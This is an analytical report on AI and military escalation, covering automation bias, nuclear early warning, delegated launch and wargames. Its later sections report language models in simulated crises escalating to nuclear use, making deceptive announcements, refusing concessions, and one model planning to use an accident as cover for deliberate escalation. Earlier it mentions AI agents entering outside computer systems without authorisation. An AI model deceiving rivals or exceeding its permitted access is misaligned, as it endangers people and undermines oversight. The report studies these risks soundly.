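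A government can still limit its own systems. A ship's software could stop after a fixed number of shots until an officer renewed its authority, which would limit how far any feedback could go. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes related software that can pause an attack when it detects civilians or symbols marking humanitarian sites. But a ship under attack might need to fire again during a pause, so governments can more easily accept limits on weapons that attack distant targets than on those that protect a crew.

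### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's armed forces also used. Seven minutes later, according to AeroXplorer's *Mixed Signals*, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. It was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was a fighter descending to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Snopes notes that crew members also remembered a military transponder code that no console had shown. Another American warship, the *Sides*, which was not in a gun battle at the time, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it harmless.

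*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct identification of an airliner. That slightly overstates it, because Aegis gave the crew accurate measurements but did not tell them that the aircraft was civilian. They misread the machine more than they overruled it. The case still supports the argument that machines can steady a crisis because they do not panic. A simple program comparing one altitude reading with the next would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

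The crew's mistakes also reached the top of the American government. The first official account described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Iran's government refused to believe that the attack was an accident. But about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and some historians think it did so partly because it feared that the United States was entering the war. So a government that mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack may back down rather than retaliate.

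Patriot missile systems shot down the British Tornado and the American F/A-18 in 2003 after misidentifying them, and the Patriot crews trusted the systems. MIT Technology Review reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriots' operating procedure had been "largely automatic". The board also criticised the Patriots' poor identification of aircraft and their failure to combine data with other sensors, according to SpaceNews. Between the two fatal accidents, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked a radar in self-defence, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

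The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of the Patriots' engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches two aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. Yet the Patriots correctly identified almost every aircraft they detected. American and allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, a large share of engagements can be mistakes even if the error rate is very low.

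The automatic settings would have made more sense against the much heavier missile attack the United States had expected. Commanders who set up their defences for the worst case may therefore cause accidents when the attack is lighter. This would be especially dangerous in a crisis before war has begun, when nearly every aircraft on the radar is harmless.

### Measuring automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The researchers taught 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.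 The researchers randomly chose whether to describe the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

The participants least familiar with AI changed their answers after AI advice about 19% of the time. The rate peaked at 29% among people with some familiarity and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. However, their figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them.

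Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time and the public 18%.

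This suggests that officers may be less gullible than critics of military AI fear, though it doesn't show that military training is the reason. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for these scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and by then people had more experience of AI.

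Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, but that figure is probably misleading. It would make distrust of AI a bigger problem than excessive trust. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals (516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public) are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If they counted all of those, many of the apparent rejections came from people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

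The experiment may also underestimate automation bias in real targeting. Its participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while an analyst using Maven first sees a possible target that the software has marked. The experiment also could not measure errors in which an operator does nothing because the machine failed to raise an alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

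### One flaw in many machines

An operator who misreads a screen usually affects only one ship or battery, but a software flaw can affect every unit that runs the same program. Suppose 100 batteries each have a 1% chance of misidentifying an aircraft on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, an average of one battery will make a mistake each day, and ten or more will almost never do so on the same day. If one shared flaw causes all the mistakes, all 100 batteries will fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none will fail on the other days. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but a rival that might forgive one stray missile is unlikely to believe that 100 were fired by accident.

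Civilian software has failed on this scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw can correct it everywhere, whereas an army has to train each new crew to avoid the last one's mistakes. This helps most in peacetime, when there is time to investigate. In a crisis, the first sign of a flaw might be an attack it causes. Armed forces could reduce the risk by introducing updates gradually and running different programs on different units, though both would cost money and slow improvements.

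### Intrusions that no government ordered

A mistake is more dangerous if the other side thinks a government planned it. In 2026, AI companies' agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, entered outside computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government portal. Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack because it is an ally of the United States, where the leading AI companies are based. China might mistake a similar intrusion for an American attack during a confrontation over Taiwan.

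How a government interprets an intrusion depends heavily on what it already expects. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 1% chance in any week that an American company's AI agent will enter one of their networks by accident. In calm times, they think there is a 0.1% chance each week of a deliberate American intrusion that looks the same. If they discover an intrusion, they should conclude there is about a 9% chance it was deliberate. In a crisis, they might put the weekly chance of a deliberate intrusion at 5%. The same evidence would then mean an 83% chance it was deliberate.

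An apology would not help much, because the American government would probably deny responsibility even if it had carried out the intrusion. Its denial would be harder to believe if the company supplied AI to the Pentagon. Even if the Chinese officials traced the intrusion to the company's data centre, they might not know whether the company's own AI agent, a customer or an intelligence agency was responsible. The suspected Chinese state hackers who used Claude in 2025, for example, were customers.

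Governments have made this kind of mistake without AI. In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators had traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The United States avoided a serious error because it did not retaliate before the investigation finished.

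AI agents could make such errors more likely by entering many networks before anyone at the company notices. They could also make the errors easier to explain, because a company can record every command its agents give. Those records would help only if the other government received them quickly and could check that they were genuine. A government can take weeks to investigate a break-in at a public portal, but it may not feel able to wait if the break-in is at a network that controls its air defences or nuclear forces, since a real attack might begin by disabling them.

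## Nuclear warning, hidden weapons and delegated launch

A president who learns of a nuclear attack on the United States has a few minutes to decide whether to fire the country's land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. AI might give leaders better warnings and a little more time. Leaders can safely wait if their submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack, but AI might help an enemy find these weapons. It might also tempt governments to hand part of the launch decision to machines.

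### Arsenals without limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each see more of the other's arsenal. Over 15 years the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons they were moving, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), and inspected each other's bases. Russia stopped the notifications and suspended inspections during the war in Ukraine, before the treaty expired, though the State Department thought Russia had not gone far above the cap, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

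Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a Russian offer to keep the limits informally, and that the US Navy soon began loading more missiles onto some submarines. The estimates below come from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) and from Federation of American Scientists figures in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

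| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,400 | About 1,800 |
| United States | About 3,700 | About 1,800 |
| China | About 620 | Up to 34 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. But China added only about 20 in 2025, and it would have to add about 76 a year, nearly four times as many, to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

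Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's force has always depended on whom its leaders see as their main adversary. If he is right, China is likely to build more whenever American weapons seem better able to destroy its missiles. Many people in Washington instead see the buildup as an attempt to catch up quickly with the American arsenal. In November 2026 the three countries' presidents agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, but announced no steps towards limits.

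### Half an hour, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline of an American response to a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer and a critic of rapid launch. The last column of the table is an assessment of what AI could change.

| Minutes after Russia launches | What happens | What AI could change |
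|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust | Very little |
| 1–4 | Warning teams judge whether the threat is real | Faster analysis |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers | Little, because people still have to answer the phone |
| 9–10 | A general explains the threat and the options | Clearer displays |
| 10–17 | The president decides, while radars confirm the attack | Any minutes saved earlier could go here |
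| 17–22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and crews unlock their missiles | Little |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land | Nothing |

This gives the president at most seven minutes, which fits the Congressional Research Service's figure of less than ten. If AI saved four of the nine minutes between detection and the end of the briefing, the president would have eleven. But the radars can't pick up the missiles until the middle of their flight, so AI can't speed up their confirmation of the attack, which comes between minutes 10 and 15 in Blair's timeline. The extra four minutes would come before the radars had picked up anything, and a president who waited until minute 15 for confirmation would still have only two minutes left.

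AI could also slow the assessment down. If the software classified an attack as real and the officers doubted it, they would need to find out why the software had done so, and three minutes may not be enough.

The steps other than the president's decision take 15 minutes in Blair's timeline. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive by then, leaving the president no time to decide. American planners have worried about this for decades. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), called a "fire on warning doctrine" the best military answer to submarine missiles aimed at American silos.

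Nobody can recall a missile after launch, and people make mistakes with hurried orders. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, accidentally sent a practice launch order as a real one.

The deadline matters mainly for the 400 or so warheads in silos, whose locations Russia knows. Submarines at sea would survive, and in Blair's timeline they start firing only after the Russian warheads have landed. A president willing to lose the silo missiles could therefore wait, unless the attack seemed likely to kill the country's leaders or cut their communications.

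*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study of this problem commissioned by Congress, recommends making weapons and communications harder to destroy and preparing advisers better. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option of launching quickly because they think it helps to deter an attack. Critics reply that a president without this option would have to wait for better information. Both sides can agree that survivable weapons relieve the pressure to decide quickly far more than a faster briefing could.

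Chambers and colleagues also want earlier warning, based on signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. AI is well suited to searching satellite images and intercepted messages for these signs, and it could give leaders days of warning instead of minutes. But signs of preparation are easy to misread. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a programme called RYAN to detect plans for a Western surprise attack. Its officers abroad watched for clues such as lights burning late in government offices. According to an American intelligence review from 1990, the KGB also used a computer model to rate Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and considered a score below 60 dangerous. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The United States was not planning an attack, but the score gave frightened Soviet officials another reason to expect one.

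### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Bomber and missile forces went on alert and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, according to Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association. Radar stations reported no missiles, and officers cancelled the alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who loaded a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead attributes it to routine testing of an overworked computer system.

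PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that on 3 June 1980 American warning screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and that different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft anyway. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty 46-cent chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. The repairs and changes that followed cost more than $16 million. GAO, the congressional auditor, later said that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

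One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call Carter when he heard that it was false. The National Security Archive says this was the 1979 alarm, while Kimball says it was the one in June 1980.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had not expected the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles and had distrusted the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

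Some people think the American alarms were less dangerous than they sound. According to Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that misleading signals would recur, but that there was no chance anyone would take an irreversible step because of them. A Senate report that year found that the Pentagon had never called a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of alert meeting, according to an opinion article on Warrior Maven. Both American alarms came when people had other sensors to consult and little reason to expect an attack. Petrov's case is more worrying because it came less than four weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

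AI would have helped with some of these alarms more than others. In 1980, even simple software could have detected that the numbers contradicted each other. The 1979 data had been designed to look like an attack, so an AI model that received only those data would probably have classified them as a real one. In 1983, the satellites had been in service for about a year, so engineers had few past mistakes on which to train software.

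China is now building its own warning system. The Pentagon says that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes, and that ground radars can probably check the alert. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) compares this system with the American and Russian ones. The Pentagon also thinks that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into silos so that it can fire them on warning (Breaking Defense, 2025). Korda's team has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm that number, and China still seems to store most warheads away from their missiles. If China starts to keep many missiles ready to fire, it will depend on new sensors with a short record, as Petrov did.

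### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose that on any given day the chance of a real attack is one in a million, that the warning system detects 99% of attacks and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

In a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms. If better software cut false alarms to one in a million days, about half of all alarms would be real. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change the chance that an alarm is real.

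The answer depends heavily on what leaders already expect, as it does with an unexplained network intrusion. The lower half of this table covers a hypothetical crisis in which leaders put the daily chance at one in 1,000.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 day in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 day in a million | 50% |
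| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in a million | 99.9% |

These starting odds are guesses, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear power. Frightened leaders may guess too high and then treat an alarm caused by a faulty chip as near-certain proof of an attack. False alarms may also be more common in a crisis, when forces are moving and an enemy may be jamming sensors.

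The rate of false alarms depends on what counts as one. The 1980 Senate report found that in 18 months the American system produced 147 alarms that made officers assess a possible attack. Four of these, or about one every 137 days, led to a more senior conference. At one-in-a-million odds of an attack, about one in 7,400 alarms at that rate would be real.

The calculation also treats the system as a single sensor and leaves out what the alarm shows, although the small number of missiles was one of Petrov's best reasons for doubt. If radars confirmed 99% of real attacks but wrongly confirmed one satellite false alarm in 100, an alarm from both would be real about half the time, even with the original satellites. The radars help this much only if their mistakes are independent of the satellites' mistakes. If the same AI model interprets the data from both, one flaw could produce a false alarm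 and its confirmation.

People may also trust a better warning system more. Suppose false alarms became 100 times rarer, but leaders would launch after one in five of them instead of one in 1,000. The chance of a mistaken launch on a given day would double, from one in 10 million to one in 5 million.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

If AI helped a country find its rival's hidden weapons, it would weaken the rival's ability to retaliate after an attack (its second-strike capability), giving the rival less reason to delay a launch. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons, better sensors and faster data processing were already making nuclear forces much easier to destroy.

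An attacker has to find and destroy nearly every launcher, because one surviving missile can destroy a city. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one does not depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
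| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Even at 99%, the attacker would have a 39% chance of facing retaliation. Missile defences improve the attacker's odds, because a system that could not stop hundreds of missiles might stop two or three survivors. This is one reason Russia and China object to American missile defence. The Trump administration's planned Golden Dome system could cost an estimated $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

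An attacker who finds a mobile launcher can lose it again before a missile arrives. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres during a missile's 30-minute flight, which puts it somewhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys trucks within three kilometres, the attacker would need about 70 warheads to cover that area, or fewer if there are few roads. If the missile takes only five minutes, two warheads may be enough. AI that searches images faster therefore helps most when the attacker also has weapons close by or can redirect them in flight. Clouds don't stop radar satellites, but tunnels and decoys can still defeat them. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed success. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, but Russia and China are larger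 and less open than Iraq.

Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and most light. Navies listen for them or look for the small disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. That disturbance shrinks with the cube of distance, so a sensor twice as far away receives an eighth of the signal. If a submarine can hide in 10 million square kilometres of ocean and an underwater drone can detect it from five kilometres away, a navy would need about 127,000 drones to watch the whole area at once. AI can pick out a faint sound from background noise, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it.

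An attacker would do better to wait outside a port and follow each submarine as it leaves. Longer-range missiles help submarines avoid being followed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, report that China tested its JL-2 submarine missile to a range of more than 7,200 kilometres in July. That range is too short to reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon thinks China has replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3, which lets submarines stay closer to home, where the Chinese navy can protect them.

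These doubts make a successful first strike against Russia or China unlikely for now. But a country that fears one may act before anybody builds the necessary technology. The Soviet navy learned, partly from John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, that American submarines were secretly following its own. It then kept more of its missile submarines in defended waters near home. That response was fairly safe, but a government could instead put more missiles on alert or plan to launch on warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous for both countries. Leaders who overrate their own sensors might also strike first, believing that none of the enemy's nuclear weapons would survive.

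### Perimeter and the case for delegated launch

A government can also prepare its forces to retaliate after its leaders are dead. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. The best-known account, journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), relies partly on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

In Hoffman's account, leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Sensors would monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, one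 of these rockets sent a launch order and a real missile without a warhead took off.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without the duty officers, but the leadership rejected it. Some Western writers nevertheless describe the system as fully automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service, but outsiders don't know how much of it Russia has automated since.

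The argument for such a system is that it removes the benefit of killing a country's leaders first. It could also make those leaders more patient. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that his forces would retaliate if the attack was real. For this reason, Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

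In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build an AI-based system with a similar purpose. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles were leaving the president too little time to respond. Blair's timeline partly supports this, because he expected stealthy Russian cruise missiles to reach their targets undetected. However, engineers would have to train such a system on simulations because they have no real nuclear attacks to use, and the 1979 alarm probably came from simulated data.

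Having people in the bunker does not remove the danger either. If a conventional attack or a technical fault cut communications and a nuclear weapon exploded by accident, the duty officers would have to decide whether to launch with less information than almost anyone else in the government.

Delegated launch would have to be very reliable to make a country safer. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and its leaders have a 1% chance of launching each time. On average, they would launch by mistake once every 1,000 years. If a system like Perimeter halved that risk by letting leaders wait, it would make the country safer only if its own mistakes caused fewer than one launch every 2,000 years. No test programme could show that, because the crises in which the system would have to work hardly ever happen.

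Britain's way of delegating the decision allows more time. Each prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, who would open them only if an attack had destroyed the government. The commanders would first try to establish that Britain had stopped functioning. They would have far more than 30 minutes to do this, because an enemy would still have to find the submarines. A country with submarines that can hide therefore gets most of the deterrence of Perimeter without making a machine or a bunker crew decide within minutes.

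Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulations and doing routine monitoring. Governments keep these systems so secret that outsiders cannot confirm this.

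## How people and language models behave in simulated crises

No war between automated forces has taken place, so nobody knows how leaders would behave in one. Researchers instead simulate crises, with either experienced officials or language models playing national leaders. These simulations can show how a mistake might unfold, but they are much less reliable for estimating how likely it is, because no lives are at stake and the designers often make sure the crisis gets worse.

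### Autonomy as a signal

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory report that included a wargame with autonomous forces. Players chose how much freedom to give their machines and used that choice to show resolve. The machines' speed also led to inadvertent escalation. Together these findings are worrying, because commanders who show resolve by giving their machines more freedom also have less time to stop them.

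The report also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a rival ship turns away, a captain may realise that its crew wants to end the fight, while software built to find threats may keep classifying the ship as a threat. But these conclusions come from a single game, which shows only that such escalation can happen.

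Giving machines control can also make a nuclear threat more believable. The economist Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that leaders can gain an advantage by making it impossible for themselves to back down, because the other side then has to. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), using survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia and a nuclear threat. In some versions, an automated system would carry out the threat. Participants tended to find the automated threat more credible, and it could make them more willing to back down.

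A threat that makes the other side back down more often can still make war more likely if it is more likely to be carried out when it fails. Suppose an ordinary nuclear threat succeeds 60% of the time, and the leader who made it carries it out in 5% of the cases where it fails. The chance of nuclear war is then 2%. An automated threat might succeed 80% of the time, but if the system launched in half of the remaining cases, the chance would be 10%. The participants also read about the automated system as a fact, whereas a real government would have to work out whether its rival was bluffing.

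### Not knowing what the rival's AI can do

According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, earlier claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames rather than on tests. In early 2023 CSIS therefore ran two games as a randomised experiment. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional country, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with Purple, a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other learned only that Purple had some. Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent over three rounds and ended with conventional strikes on Green's satellites, warning radars and airfields.

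Knowing about Purple's AI made no significant difference to the players' overall strategy, to which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or to how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Most players in both groups combined measures such as diplomacy, sanctions and military steps. But in the last round, the players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a stronger conventional response.

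CSIS takes the first result as evidence against the idea that AI inherently escalates crises. The games can't support such a broad conclusion, because Purple had AI in both groups and no machine made any decisions. RAND's players commanded machines that could act, so the two studies don't contradict each other. With only 29 players, CSIS could also have missed a fairly large effect. If 9 of 15 players in one group and 4 of 14 in the other made the same choice, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

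The one significant difference might also be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and at the usual threshold, six comparisons have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. If the difference is real, governments could make a crisis safer by telling each other roughly where their armed forces use AI.

### The first games with language models

Researchers can run far more wargames with language models than with busy officials. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a wargame in which one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models they tested escalated at first, none calmed the situation over the course of a game, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was also the only one not trained on people's ratings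 of its answers, which suggests that such training restrains models.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis with no nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their answers.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

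On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an action and then chose one. The announcement could be a lie. The 30 possible actions were described in words. Payne gave each action a value that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on cities. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward had a value of 175, a tactical nuclear strike 450 and a threat to destroy cities 850.

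The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions, including threats, carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was accidental.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
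| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |
| Games with tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games with threats to cities or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games with all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages cover 14 appearances by each model, with a game against itself counted as two. They slightly overstate the use of tactical weapons, because Payne counts every action with a value of 450 or more. That includes threats to cities, which in three cases came before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

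GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games with and without a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's stayed at around 850. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when it was losing, and its rivals learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, its reputation for restraint helped it surprise them. In one game it was fairly restrained for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, just after Gemini had predicted that it was bluffing. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 cautious and that the deadline overcame this caution, but he can't check this from outside OpenAI.

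In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which happened in 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The models also did little to clear up accidents. They could have said publicly that an escalation was unintended, but in one game Claude reasoned that its accident would provide cover for the deliberate escalation it was planning. A real leader might be tempted to do the same. But an unexplained accident could be disastrous in a crisis that both sides want to end.

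### How much the game explains

The scoring rule rewarded escalation but not peace. A person trying to win Payne's game would also avoid concessions, so the lack of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first seems. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest concession, a symbolic gesture with a value of −5, would have lost the models hardly more territory than returning to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times.

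The effect of deadlines is hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios, which differed between games with and without deadlines. The games without a deadline were about a test of an alliance or a rising power's challenge to a declining one. Those with a deadline were about a race for rare earth deposits, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow the government or an expected nuclear attack. In the nuclear attack scenario, the models were told that success required decisive nuclear action. In the plot scenario, they were told that "all options must be considered". All three cases of all-out nuclear war came from these two scenarios.

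There is still some evidence that the deadline itself mattered. The instructions for the rare earths race did not mention nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 reached 450 and 725 in its two games there. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even when it expected a nuclear attack, though he gives no figures. Across the whole tournament, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with so few games.

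Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out war twice, after choosing a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. The game's accident rule turned both choices into attacks on cities, but a few of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.

Nuclear use also looks more common when measured as a share of games than as a share of choices. Payne found 28 choices with a value of 450 or more that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11% of all choices. A model that makes a dangerous choice fairly rarely can still make one in most games, because one such choice on any turn is enough, and the same applies to a real crisis that lasts for weeks.

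### Asking the same question again

A game unfolds differently each time, so it is hard to tell whether a model has a stable tendency. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues from CSIS and the company Scale AI instead asked eight models standalone multiple-choice questions. They took 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, changed which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

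Half of the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis. In these, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they much more often recommended threatening to use them. The share of answers that recommended either threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

Many of these recommendations changed when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent model. Gemini was the most consistent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

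When a model gives different answers to the same question, people can keep asking until they get the advice they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks it five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. He can then show his superiors only that answer.

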